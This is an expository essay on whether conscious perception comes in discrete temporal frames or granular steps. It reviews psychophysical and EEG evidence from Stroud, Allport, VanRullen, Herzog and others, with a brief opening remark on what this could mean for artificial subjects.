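# Is conscious perception discrete or granular? The evidence and what it means for artificial subjects

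## What it would mean for conscious perception to be granular

Conscious perception is what a person is aware of through the senses, such as the red of a tomato, the pitch of a note, or a bird crossing the sky. It is granular if it changes only in steps and there is a smallest possible step, in time or in quality, called its grain. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, trace the idea to the Abhidharma Buddhists of the third century BC, who taught that perception is a series of separate moments.

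Most people's own experience seems to count against granular perception. The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that consciousness "does not appear to itself chopped up in bits" (quoted in *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape*). But two flashes that follow each other closely enough look like one, and nobody notices a small enough change in the colour of a wall. One might infer from these limits that perception has pieces, and that differences too small to notice fall inside a single piece. In *Is perception discrete or continuous?*, VanRullen and Koch (2003) defended separate processing periods partly on such grounds. They thought the continuous view was more intuitive but could not account for a large body of measurements.

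Whether conscious perception is granular may matter for artificial subjects, meaning machines that would have conscious experience, if such machines are possible. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger requires a conscious system to represent simple qualities, such as an even patch of red, as perfectly smooth (he calls this ultrasmoothness). That requirement would need reconsidering if human experience itself turned out to be granular.

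### Three claims that share the word "discrete"

One claim is that perception is divided in time into frames, or perceptual moments. A frame is a stretch of time whose contents the perceiver registers together, as one unit, before the next frame replaces it. White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, found that the many proposals he reviewed share the idea that two events can seem to happen at different times only if they fall in different frames. Suppose that frames last 100 milliseconds (ms) and that two flashes come 40 ms apart, at random relative to the frames. A boundary will fall between the flashes on 40 percent of occasions, and only then should they look successive, so the same pair should look different on different occasions. Few researchers think that a single frame holds everything a person perceives at once. Most of the proposals White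 reviewed were for frames in vision alone, or in some process within it such as attention.

Experiences can be brief without being discrete. Some philosophers think the stream of consciousness consists of momentary snapshots, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* point out that there could be infinitely many snapshots, forming a true continuum. A theory of frames needs units with definite successors, but no snapshot in such a continuum would have a next one, just as no point on a line has a next point.

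A different claim is that the qualities of experience are granular. Perhaps a person can experience only a finite number of shades of red or levels of brightness, so that when a lamp brightens smoothly, its experienced brightness increases in steps. This wouldn't make perception discrete in time, because each step could come at any instant. And if perception did come in discrete frames, its qualities could still vary continuously, because each frame could contain any level of brightness.

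The word also describes how a stimulus enters awareness. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, think awareness is either full or absent, with a sharp jump between the two. Supporters of recurrent processing theory, who locate consciousness in feedback within sensory areas, think awareness comes in degrees. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, report that experiments support both sides. In their own experiment, participants saw a scene for a tenth of a second while picking out a letter, judged whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-point scale. When the letter task was harder, clarity ratings rose more gradually with the scene's contrast, which Kumar and Srinivasan take as a sign of more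 graded awareness. But all-or-none perception would also produce a gentle average slope if its threshold varied from trial to trial, so the average curve alone cannot settle whether awareness was graded.

This last use of the word covers two ideas. Herzog and colleagues propose that all the features of an object become conscious together, which is a claim about timing. The workspace claim is about degree, and one claim can be true without the other. On the "partial awareness" hypothesis, which Kumar and Srinivasan describe, the colour of a printed word might reach awareness while its meaning does not, even if each feature enters in an all-or-none way. And a stimulus that enters awareness all at once could still enter at any instant, with a hue from anywhere in a continuous range.

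### Vehicle and content

A representation can have steps even when what it represents is continuous. A film projector shows 24 still frames a second, one about every 42 ms, but the film depicts a man walking smoothly across a street. The frames are the vehicle, the thing that does the representing, and the walk is the content, the thing represented. A continuous vehicle can also represent content that has steps, as when a speaker says "the hand of the clock jumped three times" in one unbroken breath.

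In perception, the vehicle is a state or process in the brain, and the content is what the person perceives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), philosophers who explain experience by what it represents distinguish sharply between the two. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents, just as the word "red" need not be red.

The film illustrates this distinction, but it is poor evidence that experience consists of stills. White notes that the image on the screen is also a series of stills, so the smoothness must come from the viewer's visual system. Viewers do not see the stills as stills. Anyone who thinks consciousness is a series of static experiences still has to explain how that series could seem to contain motion.

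Vehicle and content are hard to separate in the case of time, because brain events both happen in time and represent it. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the Observer*, compare the brain to the British Empire before the telegraph. British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, fifteen days after a truce was signed in Belgium. Suppose news of the battle reaches the commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the truce on day 40. He can still tell that the truce came first, because the letters are dated. Messages can therefore represent events in a different order from the one in which they arrive.

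The philosopher D. H. Mellor, whom Dennett and Kinsbourne quote, thought time was an exception because a person must perceive the earlier of two events first in order to perceive that it came first. They reject this as a general rule but accept that it is partly right. At an early stage of vision, the order in which two film frames arrive may be all that distinguishes a spot moving left from one moving right, so the timing of the signals has to be accurate there. Once a circuit has determined the direction, the brain can pass on the result with much less precise timing.

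The disagreement matters for granularity because it affects how one can argue from the timing of experience to the timing of its content. Some theorists accept what the philosopher Izchak Miller called the principle of presentational concurrence, which says that the time an experience takes matches the time it presents. Such an argument needs this principle or some other support.

### Measuring what a person can tell apart

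The usual measure of a sensory limit is the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference between stimuli that an observer detects at a set rate. For example, an observer might lift many different pairs of weights and say which weight in each pair is heavier. In a two-choice test like this, the rate is often 75 percent correct, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

For many kinds of stimulus the JND grows in proportion to the stimulus, a regularity known as Weber's law:

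ΔI / I = k

I is the starting intensity, ΔI the JND, and k a constant for that kind of stimulus. If k is 0.02, an observer who starts with 100 grams needs a difference of 2 grams to notice a change, and one who starts with 1,000 grams needs 20. The law is approximate and is least accurate for the faintest and strongest stimuli.

The rate of correct answers used to define a just noticeable difference (JND) is a convention. An experimenter who requires 90 percent correct will get a larger JND from the same observer than one who requires a lower rate, and the observer may still do somewhat better than chance on differences below the JND. What a JND shows about experience is also disputed. The philosopher Ned Block argues that telling two magnitudes apart does not prove that they look or sound different.

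For time, a common test uses two brief flashes in the same place. The experimenter varies the gap between them, and the observer reports one flash or two. The two-flash fusion threshold is the gap at which the observer reliably tells two flashes from one, often again at 75 percent correct. Samaha and Romei (2024), in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, give 40 to 60 ms as typical for adults. Two flashes with a long gap last longer overall than a single flash, so an observer could answer from duration alone. To rule this out, Samaha and Postle (2015) lengthened the single flashes to match the pairs.

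How finely people resolve time depends on the sense, the task and the conditions. Herzog and colleagues give 1 to 3 ms for telling apart two clicks, about 10 ms for two taps on the skin and about 25 ms for two flashes, well under the range in Samaha and Romei. People need a gap of 20 to 50 ms to say which of two stimuli came first. *A Simulated Visual Field Defect Impairs Temporal Processing* (2025) lists viewing conditions, arousal and the daily body clock among the influences on the flash threshold.

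### Rhythm, frequency and phase

Much of the evidence about perceptual timing comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which Giesbrecht and Garrett (2024) describe as a direct measure of neural activity. Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages that large groups of neurons produce together. Plotted against time, the voltage makes a wavy line, and a brain rhythm is a pattern of waves that repeats fairly regularly.

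Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Dividing 1,000 by the frequency gives the length of one cycle in milliseconds. The alpha rhythm, which is strongest at the back of the head, repeats about 8 to 13 times a second, so each cycle lasts about 77 to 125 ms. Some perceptual limits are close to this length, so researchers have long suspected that they are connected to the alpha rhythm.

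Phase is the point a rhythm has reached in its cycle at a given instant, such as a peak or a trough. In a 10 Hz rhythm, two flashes 50 ms apart arrive at opposite phases. To test whether phase affects perception, experimenters show a target so faint that people often miss it, sort the trials by the phase of the rhythm just before the target appeared, and compare performance. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, did this with six observers, who each completed 6,020 trials. Sensitivity to the target varied with alpha phase, though the researchers acknowledge that recent attempts to replicate phase effects on detection have failed.

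Such a result would support rhythmic sampling, a regular rise and fall in sensitivity to input, but it would not be enough to show that experience comes in frames. Sensitivity could rise and fall without dividing experience into units, just as a lamp can brighten and dim ten times a second without ever going dark.

### Resolution, grain and the experience of grain

Resolution is how finely an observer can tell stimuli apart. A limit on resolution does not imply that perception is granular. Somebody reading a mercury thermometer may be unable to tell 20.0 degrees from 20.05, even though the mercury moves continuously. In vision, two discs that appear within about 40 ms of each other look simultaneous, and some researchers concluded that a percept lasts at least 40 ms. Herzog and colleagues reply that the experiment reveals only a limit on unconscious processing. The response to the first disc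 might outlast the disc and overlap with the response to the second. To infer a frame, one would have to rule out this overlap and show that the discs looked simultaneous because they shared a frame.

The grain of perception also doesn't determine its resolution. White compares perception to a digital photograph, whose pixels are usually much smaller than anything the eye can pick out. Conscious perception might similarly have a grain far too fine for a person to notice, perhaps set by the way neurons work. Coarse steps can also carry fine detail. A camera that photographs a stopwatch once a second records times to a hundredth of a second, and a brain that formed percepts only occasionally could still represent durations precisely.

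Hearing can register differences in time that people don't experience as one event following another. People use differences of microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear to locate it, but they hear a single sound coming from a certain direction. They hear two sounds only when the difference reaches about 5 ms. Dennett and Kinsbourne cite a similar result from Robert Efron, whose subjects could distinguish pairs of stimuli that differed only in order, even when the gap was far too short for them to say which stimulus came first.

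Discrete steps in brain activity need not appear in experience either. In *How Long Depends on How Fast* (2013), people watched lights that flickered at different rates. The rate at which they called the light steady on 90 percent of trials averaged 49.4 Hz, with individuals ranging from 30.6 to 81.9 Hz. Above that threshold, their brains still responded in time with the flicker, even though the light looked steady. The theory in *Time consciousness* (Kent and Wittmann, 2021) similarly separates nonconscious processing in discrete "functional moments" from a continuous "experienced moment" that spans a few seconds. To infer frames of experience from a brain rhythm, one must show that experience takes its timing from that rhythm.

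Even if experience itself comes in steps, people might not notice. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* (2020) argues that they would experience no gap. If A and B are successive moments of experience, an experience of a gap between them would be a further moment, C, so A and B would not be successive after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a succession of experiences from an experience of succession. Suppose five people stand in a row facing a tennis match, and each in turn opens their eyes for an instant. Five experiences occur, one after another, but nobody sees the ball move. By the same reasoning, a series of experiences that differ by jumps is not in itself an experience of jumping, which requires a later experience that registers the difference.

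People could still notice large enough steps, because they can compare what they see now with what they remember from a moment ago. The argument in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* deals with jarring changes only by assuming that neighbouring moments barely differ. White describes a patient with akinetopsia, a loss of motion vision, who said she saw the world as a series of static images and who could not judge when to stop pouring tea. If healthy perception also consists of static frames, it must seem smooth either because the frames are too short to tell apart or because the brain fills in the change between them. The smoothness people report therefore limits how coarse any steps could be, but it cannot show that there are none.

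Seeing something move in steps does not show that perception itself happens in steps. When someone watches the second hand of a station clock jump, the hand is moving in steps, but their perception of it may be continuous.

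## The view that perception runs in moments or rhythmic samples

The modern theory of perceptual moments began in 1947 with a guess about how the brain is wired. Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, who built early mathematical models of neurons, proposed that the cortex takes in signals in a repeating cycle and averages whatever arrives during each one. They linked this cycle to the alpha rhythm. The psychologist John Stroud worked out what this would mean for experience. Averaging discards the order in which signals arrive, so events within one cycle should seem simultaneous, and people should notice change only by comparing the result of one cycle with that of the next. Stroud called the unit a psychological moment and, according to White, put its length at about 100 ms, with a range from around 50 to 200 ms.

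Stroud's case rested on unrelated experiments that pointed to periods of similar length. In 1936 Georg von Békésy had measured how intense a low tone must be for a listener to hear it, and found that this threshold changed in steps as the tone's frequency changed. Stroud could account for the frequencies at which the steps occurred by assuming that the brain adds up sound over periods of 106 ms. He found comparable periods in studies of brightness matching, reaction times and the effect of short bursts of noise on speech.

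Other findings seemed to support this. R. A. Block, in *Time and Consciousness*, describes a 1903 experiment in which observers saw the six letters of a word one after another. All of them reported that the letters appeared simultaneously if the series took less than about 90 ms. In 1964 Tim Shallice derived a moment of about 100 ms from experiments in which one moving shape touches another and can seem to push it. Viewers saw an ordinary push when the second shape moved off within 56 ms of contact. With longer delays it seemed to stick first, and beyond 140 ms viewers no longer saw a push. White notes that later studies found impressions of pushing at much longer delays.

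These numbers agree less closely than they seem to, because a range of 50 to 200 ms would fit very different results. Elliott and Giersch (2016) report in *What Happens in a Moment* that Gerhard Brecher found limits of 55.3 ms for touch and 56.9 ms for sight in 1932, with remarkably little variation among his 14 subjects. Alfred Kristofferson proposed a clock that ticks about every 50 ms, but later allowed periods from 12 to 200 ms. Estimates also change with the brightness of the stimuli. Robert Efron and David Lee concluded in 1971 that the length of the supposed moment depends mainly on the stimulus, which makes an internal sampling mechanism less likely.

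### Fixed frames and sliding windows

Most of these results show that people combine events over a short period, but not that the period has fixed boundaries. Alan Allport made this point in 1968 by contrasting a "travelling moment" with Stroud's discrete one. Stroud's moment is like a calendar month, which has fixed boundaries, so two events a day apart can fall in different months. Allport's is like the past thirty days, a window that slides along with the present. In his version, experience at each instant takes in whatever arrived during the last stretch of time, and two events look simultaneous if the gap between them is shorter than that stretch.

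The two hypotheses predict different results for pairs of flashes. Suppose that frames of length T run on regardless of when the flashes come. If the gap between the flashes is g, and g is no longer than T, the chance that both fall in one frame is:

P(same frame) = 1 − g / T

With 100 ms frames, two stimuli have an 80 percent chance of falling in the same frame if they are 20 ms apart, 60 percent at 40 ms and zero at 100 ms, so reports of "simultaneous" should fall in a straight line as the gap grows. With a sliding window, every pair should look simultaneous until the gap exceeds the window's length, when those reports should drop suddenly to zero.

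In practice, noise blurs the drop into an S-shaped curve that can come close to a straight line. If a sliding window lasts 50 ms and its effective limit varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 37 ms, observers would answer "simultaneous" on about 75 percent of trials at a gap of 25 ms and about 25 percent at 75 ms, as they would with 100 ms frames. The two curves differ most at the ends, by only about nine percentage points.

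Frames can also produce the curve expected from a sliding window. White mentions a proposal by Ralph Haber and Maurice Hershenson that the onset of a stimulus starts the series of frames. The first flash would then always open a frame, and the second would fall inside it whenever the gap was shorter than the frame, so the curve would drop suddenly at one gap. The shape of the curve therefore cannot distinguish frames from a sliding window unless one also knows how noisy the observer is and what starts the frames.

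Judgements of order put more pressure on Stroud's version, on which a moment preserves no order at all. An observer could then only guess when both events fell in one frame, and would be right half the time. If the observer always got the order right across a boundary, the proportion of correct answers would be:

P(correct) = (1 + g / T) / 2

This gives 60 percent for events 20 ms apart and frames of 100 ms. But Block cites an experiment in which trained observers reached 75 percent at that gap. Frames would have to be no longer than 40 ms to allow that score.

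Someone who believes in frames could reply that a frame preserves some information about order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)* points out that Allport himself saw no reason in principle why discrete processing should destroy all of it. Elliott and Giersch describe evidence that the brain preserves order over very short gaps. In the experiments they discuss, two stimuli appeared 17 ms apart, one on each side of a screen. People called them simultaneous as often as stimuli that really were, yet tended to press the button on the side of the later one. This is evidence against the brain treating everything within 50 ms as one event. People might still experience it as one event, since the order affected which button they pressed but not how often they reported the stimuli as simultaneous.

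### Allport's experiment

Allport devised a display that would look different depending on whether perception used fixed frames or a sliding window. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) describes the set-up. Twelve people each watched an oscilloscope screen on which a horizontal line jumped upward through 12 positions. The screen then stayed blank for as long as the climb had taken, and the line started again from the bottom. Viewers controlled the speed. When the cycle was slow, they saw one line jumping. At higher speeds they saw several lines moving together, and at a high enough speed they saw all 12 lines at once, flickering but not moving.

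Each viewer looked for the cycle time at which movement disappeared, once by speeding the display up and once by slowing it down. If perception runs in discrete moments, the first setting should be about twice the second. With 100 ms moments, a viewer who speeds the display up should first lose the movement at a cycle of 200 ms, because the climb then fills one moment and the blank fills the next. A viewer who starts from a very fast display should see no movement until the cycle grows longer than 100 ms, when a complete cycle no longer fits into one moment. If perception instead uses a sliding window, the two settings should be the same, because the movement disappears for good only when the window always includes all 12 lines.

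Allport also ran a version without the blank period, in which the line returned to the bottom at once. The average settings were:

| Display | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Climb followed by a blank | 95.5 ms | 81.4 ms |
| Continuous climb | 86.2 ms | 70.7 ms |

With the blank, discrete moments would require a second setting of about 48 ms. The two settings differed by only 14 ms, which Madl and colleagues do not consider significant. Without the blank, even discrete moments should give a single setting, but the difference was just as large, so it probably came from the direction in which people turned the control.

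The prediction of a twofold difference depends on the moments lining up with the climb. If they were out of step, a 200 ms cycle would put part of the array in one moment and the rest in the next, and viewers might still see movement. Another of Allport's observations doesn't depend on this alignment. Near the critical speed, viewers saw almost the whole array, with a dark shadow moving through it where lines were missing.

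Suppose the line moves every 10 ms without a blank, so a cycle takes 120 ms, and each moment lasts 110 ms. The first moment contains lines 1 to 11 and misses line 12. The second contains line 12 and then lines 1 to 10, and misses line 11. The third misses line 10, so the shadow should move in the opposite direction to the lines. A sliding window of 110 ms always contains the last 11 lines and misses the one due next, so its shadow should move in the same direction as the lines. Block reports that Allport's viewers saw the shadow move in the same direction as the lines.

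This is strong evidence against moments that follow one another without overlap, at least for this kind of display. It leaves open other discrete theories, such as one Block describes in which moments overlap. Each moment is long enough to make events look simultaneous, but a new one starts every few milliseconds, which would explain why people can sometimes detect very short gaps. But as the interval between starts shrinks, overlapping moments become harder to distinguish from a sliding window, and perception would be discrete only on a scale of a few milliseconds.

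Madl and colleagues try a different repair in LIDA, their computer model of cognition. Its conscious episodes are discrete, but important contents can persist from one into the next. In a simulation of Allport's task, the movement disappeared at 96 ms in both directions with the blank and at 84 ms without it. They had adjusted the model's timing to fit human data, so the result shows only that discrete episodes with some carry-over are compatible with Allport's settings.

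### Snapshots with motion in them

The discrete view slowly lost support after Allport. Efron added to the doubts when he tested whether experienced durations come in whole multiples of a shortest one. He found that all stimuli of up to about 130 ms produced the same shortest experienced duration, but that experienced duration increased smoothly for longer stimuli. This is evidence against frames that start with the stimulus, but weaker evidence against frames that run independently of it. If independent frames lasted 100 ms, a 250 ms light would overlap three frames on half of trials and four on the rest, and the average number of frames would rise smoothly as the light lasted longer.

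Francis Crick and Christof Koch revived the idea with a different answer to the old problem of how static moments could seem to contain motion. Stroud had held that people infer motion from the differences between moments. Crick and Koch (2003), in *A framework for consciousness*, proposed instead that visual awareness is a series of static snapshots with motion "painted" on them. Similarly, a still photograph of a car could represent it as moving by carrying a label that gives its speed.

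The proposal fits Crick and Koch's wider view that each aspect of a conscious percept depends on neurons that respond specifically to it. A person who loses the relevant neurons can lose colour vision, or the ability to recognise faces, and keep the rest of their vision. Crick and Koch count the loss of motion vision as another such case. If motion is a feature like colour, one snapshot can represent it without being compared with the next. Snapshots would then be compatible with an experience of smooth motion, but this is not evidence that they exist.

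VanRullen and Koch gave the theory a more testable form in the same year. They suggested that perception might stay constant within a snapshot of variable length. Whether two events look simultaneous would then depend on both the gap between them and when they arrive relative to some process in the brain. Variable snapshots are harder to refute than Stroud's 100 ms units, because failing to find units of that length no longer counts against the theory. Testing it requires an independent sign of where one snapshot ends and the next begins. VanRullen and Koch looked for one in the rhythms of the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. VanRullen later wrote that hard evidence had been lacking at the time.

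### Rhythmic sampling without frames

By 2016 Rufin VanRullen thought the evidence had improved, but he had given up the idea of a single frame rate for all of perception. *Perceptual Cycles* (VanRullen, 2016) starts from the fact that neurons are more likely to fire at some phases of a brain rhythm than at others. If a rhythm affects a perceptual process, the process should work better at one phase and worse at the opposite one. Different processes could follow different rhythms, and VanRullen tentatively assigned about 10 Hz to sensory processing in vision and about 7 Hz to attention.

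He pictures attention as a spotlight that blinks. In one type of experiment, a cue meant to restart the rhythm is followed by a target after an interval that varies across trials. Performance rises and falls with the length of the interval, at about seven cycles per second (7 Hz). When people watch two places, the rate at each drops to 3 or 4 Hz, as expected if a single 7 Hz rhythm alternated between them. These results support the idea that people's ability to detect or respond to things varies rhythmically, but they don't show whether two events within a cycle would look simultaneous.

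VanRullen distinguishes rhythmic from discrete perception. In discrete perception, the rhythm must determine which events are grouped together in time, so an event that comes too late for one snapshot is included in the next. But he regards the difference as a matter of degree, because a rhythm in sensitivity also distorts perceived timing.

For example, suppose that a flash takes 30 ms to reach awareness at the best phase of a 10 Hz rhythm and 50 ms at the worst. Two flashes 50 ms apart would reach awareness 70 ms apart if the first arrived at the best phase and the second at the worst, but only 30 ms apart if the phases were reversed. An observer who needs a gap of at least 50 ms to tell two flashes apart would call the first pair successive and the second simultaneous.

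VanRullen thinks this brings rhythmic perception closer to discrete perception. It also weakens one of the main arguments for frames, because the same pair of flashes can look simultaneous at one phase and successive at another even without a frame boundary between them. The Timing Research Forum's discussion of *The phase of pre-stimulus alpha oscillations influences the visual perception of stimulus timing* describes how one such result could be explained by either changing excitability or frames.

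Very short gaps would separate the two better. Flashes 5 ms apart arrive at almost the same phase, so if the delay in the example varies smoothly over the cycle, it can stretch or shrink the gap by only about 3 ms. A boundary between 100 ms frames would still fall between such flashes on 5 percent of trials and assign them to different moments. The eye's responses to the flashes might overlap and hide this, but the theories do make different predictions:

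| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete frames | The same gap looks simultaneous or successive depending on where a boundary falls, even when the gap is very short | The place of the flashes in the supposed frame makes no difference, or people reliably judge order within a frame that is meant to preserve none |
| Sliding window | One critical gap separates simultaneous from successive, apart from noise | Judgements of the same gap depend on the phase of a brain rhythm |
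| Rhythmic sampling | Sensitivity rises and falls at a regular rate | A sufficiently precise test finds no such rise and fall |

Another test is whether people with faster rhythms have finer temporal resolution, as they should if each cycle is a frame. Two flashes 40 ms apart would fall in the same frame on 68 percent of trials at 8 Hz but only 50 percent at 12.5 Hz. VanRullen cites correlations in the predicted direction. Partly for that reason, he concluded that visual perception "may well be discrete after all". He also saw a possible demonstration of discrete perception in wheels that seem to turn backwards in steady light.

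VanRullen also acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. Phase typically explained 10 to 20 percent of the variation in what people perceived from trial to trial. He thought that noise in the measurements might hide a larger effect, or that the rhythms might contribute little to experience. Researchers may also have left negative results unpublished. Brain responses to a flickering light can echo for several cycles, which suggests that information passes from one cycle to the next. VanRullen thinks this may help explain why experience seems continuous, but it means that the cycles, unlike a camera's snapshots, are not independent.

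### Recent theories that assume discrete perception

Some researchers now take discrete perception as a starting point. In *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception*, Andrews and Dockree (2026) propose that breathing influences brain rhythms and so helps determine when sensory input reaches awareness. They predict, for example, that the effect of the phase of these rhythms on detection will depend on whether a person is breathing in or out. They state in a heading that neural oscillations discretize perception, and support this with evidence that detection varies with phase and that performance fluctuates rhythmically after a cue.

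Both kinds of evidence concern sensitivity, so they support rhythmic sampling without showing that there are frames. Andrews and Dockree call the findings consistent, despite recent failures to replicate phase effects on detection. Their proposal about breathing requires only that sensitivity rises and falls, so it could be correct even if there were no frames.

*Conscious active inference II* (Wiest and Puniani, 2025) defends a theory on which conscious moments are quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Part of its argument is that ordinary models of neurons change continuously and so cannot explain why perception comes in separate, non-overlapping moments. This part of the argument works only if perception does come in such moments.

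Wiest and Puniani's main evidence is that perception combines information over time. People can experience a sight and a sound as simultaneous even though the brain processes them at different speeds. In backward masking, a second stimulus can stop people from seeing one that came shortly before it. They think this rules out a sliding window, because such a window should let people perceive each new stimulus immediately, regardless of what follows it.

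But a sliding window can include a delay. Suppose what a person sees for each instant depends on everything that reached the eye from 100 ms before it to 100 ms after it. The percept would come at least 100 ms late, and a second stimulus could still suppress one shown 50 ms earlier, yet the window would move forward smoothly. Masking is therefore good evidence that perception waits for later information, but it does not show that the waiting periods have boundaries.

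Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, argue more specifically that simple sliding windows cannot explain apparent motion. When two still spots flash one after the other in different places, people can see a single spot move between them, yet the brain has no information about where the motion leads until the second spot appears. Doerig and colleagues conclude that unconscious processing integrates information continuously before a discrete conscious percept occurs.

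## The view that percepts are completed unconsciously and then appear at once

Doerig and colleagues defended a theory that Herzog and colleagues proposed in 2016 to explain why vision looks fast in some experiments and slow in others. People can see motion between two stimuli that come only 3 ms apart, and a system that took a snapshot every 40 ms would miss the second one. But other experiments suggest that the brain can take hundreds of milliseconds to determine what a person sees, so no single frame rate fits both findings.

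In this theory, perception has two stages. In the first, the brain analyses a scene unconsciously and almost continuously. Separate detectors register an object's colour, its orientation and how long it lasted. This stage can take up to 400 ms. In the second, all these features become conscious together, as one percept. Herzog and colleagues compare this to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute.

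Unlike the watch, the brain need not produce percepts at regular intervals. Herzog and colleagues suggest that the first stage ends when brain activity settles into an attractor, a stable state that a network tends towards, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The states along the way never become conscious. Settling takes longer when the problem is harder, and many problems in vision are hard. During a football match, for example, infinitely many arrangements of players in space could produce the same flat image on the retina.

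The theory does not specify whether a percept lasts until the next one replaces it or vanishes at once, with no experience until the next one appears. It also does not specify whether the attractor is itself the conscious state or only triggers a signal that makes its content conscious.

### Time labels

A percept that appears all at once must still represent events that took time. Herzog and colleagues propose that the brain records duration as a label, just as it records colour. When a green line appears for 50 ms, the percept represents it as green and as having lasted 50 ms, but the percept itself need not last 50 ms.

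In a letter to the journal *Inference* (2022), White compares this to seeing a line 30 cm long, where the percept represents that length without being 30 cm long. Labels can also represent order, so a single percept could represent that event A lasted 50 ms and began 20 ms after event B. White rejects long frames, but he thinks the brain needs such labels anyway because nobody can perceive time directly.

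The philosopher Matthias Michel makes a similar comparison with pictures, which can represent three dimensions although they have only two. Michel (2020), in *The unconscious lag between reality and conscious perception*, explains that on the two-stage theory, people experience events as following one another without having a separate experience of each in turn.

Labels explain how someone with only two or three percepts a second could still perceive the order of events a few milliseconds apart. But a continuous experience could contain the same labels, so they are not evidence that percepts come so rarely.

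The theory must also explain why people don't notice a jump from one percept to the next. Herzog and colleagues answer that no system can detect anything finer than its own resolution, just as a line of ink looks continuous although it consists of atoms. But atoms are far too small to see, whereas 400 ms is many times longer than the shortest gap people can detect. The distinction between a succession of experiences and an experience of succession offers a better answer, because the labels in each percept could represent smooth motion and no jump.

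### Two verniers that look like one

The main evidence for the theory is postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. In the colour phi illusion, for example, two discs of different colours appear one after the other, and people see a single disc that moves and seems to change colour halfway across. The second disc must therefore affect how people see the movement towards it. *Postdiction*, a review of such effects, gives a limit of about 100 to 200 ms for the classic examples. Herzog and colleagues rely on effects that last longer.

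One of these involves feature fusion. If a green disc immediately follows a red one in the same place, people see one yellow disc. The same happens with verniers, which are pairs of vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower bar shifted slightly to the left or right. If a vernier with its lower bar shifted right appears for 30 ms and one with its lower bar shifted left then replaces it for 30 ms, people see a single, nearly straight vernier. *How TMS and stimulus off/on signals modulate feature integration* reports that observers can only guess which came first.

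Scharnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, tested how long this fusion takes. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse from outside the head disturbs activity in the cortex beneath. They first adjusted the verniers so that observers reported the direction of each equally often, then applied pulses to the back of the head at different times, up to 420 ms after the first vernier appeared. According to White's letter in *Inference*, pulses between 45 and 120 ms made the second vernier dominate what people saw, while pulses between 145 and 370 ms made the first dominate.

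Information about both verniers must therefore have survived for about 370 ms, although the display lasted only 60 ms. The effect does not seem specific to TMS, since *Long-lasting visual integration of form, motion, and color* reports similar results with masking flashes of light, which also changed how colours and motions fused.

Herzog and colleagues infer that people in the TMS experiment could not have been conscious of the fused vernier before about 400 ms. This assumes that a late pulse changes a percept that is still forming. Observers respond only after the pulse, so it might instead alter an existing percept or the memory of one. Vision can still resolve short intervals despite such long processing, since a gap of 20 ms between the verniers is enough for people to see them individually.

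### Offsets that combine along a moving line

Better evidence for boundaries in time comes from a display called the sequential metacontrast paradigm. A vertical line appears briefly in the centre of a screen, followed by pairs of lines further and further out, one pair every 40 ms. People see two lines moving away from the centre. The later lines mask the central one, so nobody sees it. But if the central line is a vernier, with its lower half shifted slightly to one side of its upper half, and the others are straight, people see that offset in the moving lines. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two offsets can cancel out.

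Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, used this display to measure how far apart two offsets can be and still combine. Ten observers watched one of the moving lines for 750 ms and reported the direction of its offset. The researchers adjusted the offsets so that either one, shown alone, determined about 75 percent of answers. They then measured how often answers matched the central line's offset. Agreement near 75 percent would mean that this offset dominated, near 25 percent that the later one did, and near 50 percent that the two had cancelled.

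When the later offset came 290 or 450 ms after the start, the score was about 50 percent. At 570 ms it was about 25 percent, so people were reporting only the later offset. The researchers then explained the display and asked for the first offset only. Nobody could report it at 290 ms, but about half of the observers could at 450 ms, so the length of the period evidently differs between people.

Further experiments showed that the gap between two offsets does not by itself determine whether they combine:

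| Times of the two offsets | Gap | What observers could report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 330 ms | 330 ms | Only the combination |
| 0 and 490 ms | 490 ms | The later offset separately |
| 50 and 210 ms | 160 ms | Only the combination |
| 330 and 490 ms | 160 ms | Each offset separately |

A boundary roughly 450 ms after the display begins explains all four results. A sliding window of fixed length cannot, because one long enough to combine offsets 330 ms apart should also combine any two that are 160 ms apart. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also used a longer display, with three offsets before 450 ms and three after it. The offsets within each group combined, but the two groups did not.

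The experiments were small, with eight to ten observers in each main analysis. In the one that compared offsets at 330 and 490 ms with the central line, the researchers excluded two of 11 people because their results did not show the expected windows. For those two, offsets 330 ms apart failed to combine, while offsets 490 ms apart nearly cancelled. Excluding them made sense for testing what happens across a boundary, but it leaves out people whose results the theory does not explain.

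Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also built a model, in which each line has its own memory store. While the line is on the screen, the evidence E in its store changes according to

dE/dt = −E / τ + s

where s is +1 for an offset in one direction, −1 for the opposite offset and 0 for a straight line, and τ sets how slowly the evidence leaks away. The store keeps its value once the line disappears. At the end of the window, usually 425 ms, the model adds up all the stores and makes a noisy decision based on the total. Two equal and opposite offsets add up to zero, so the model has to guess.

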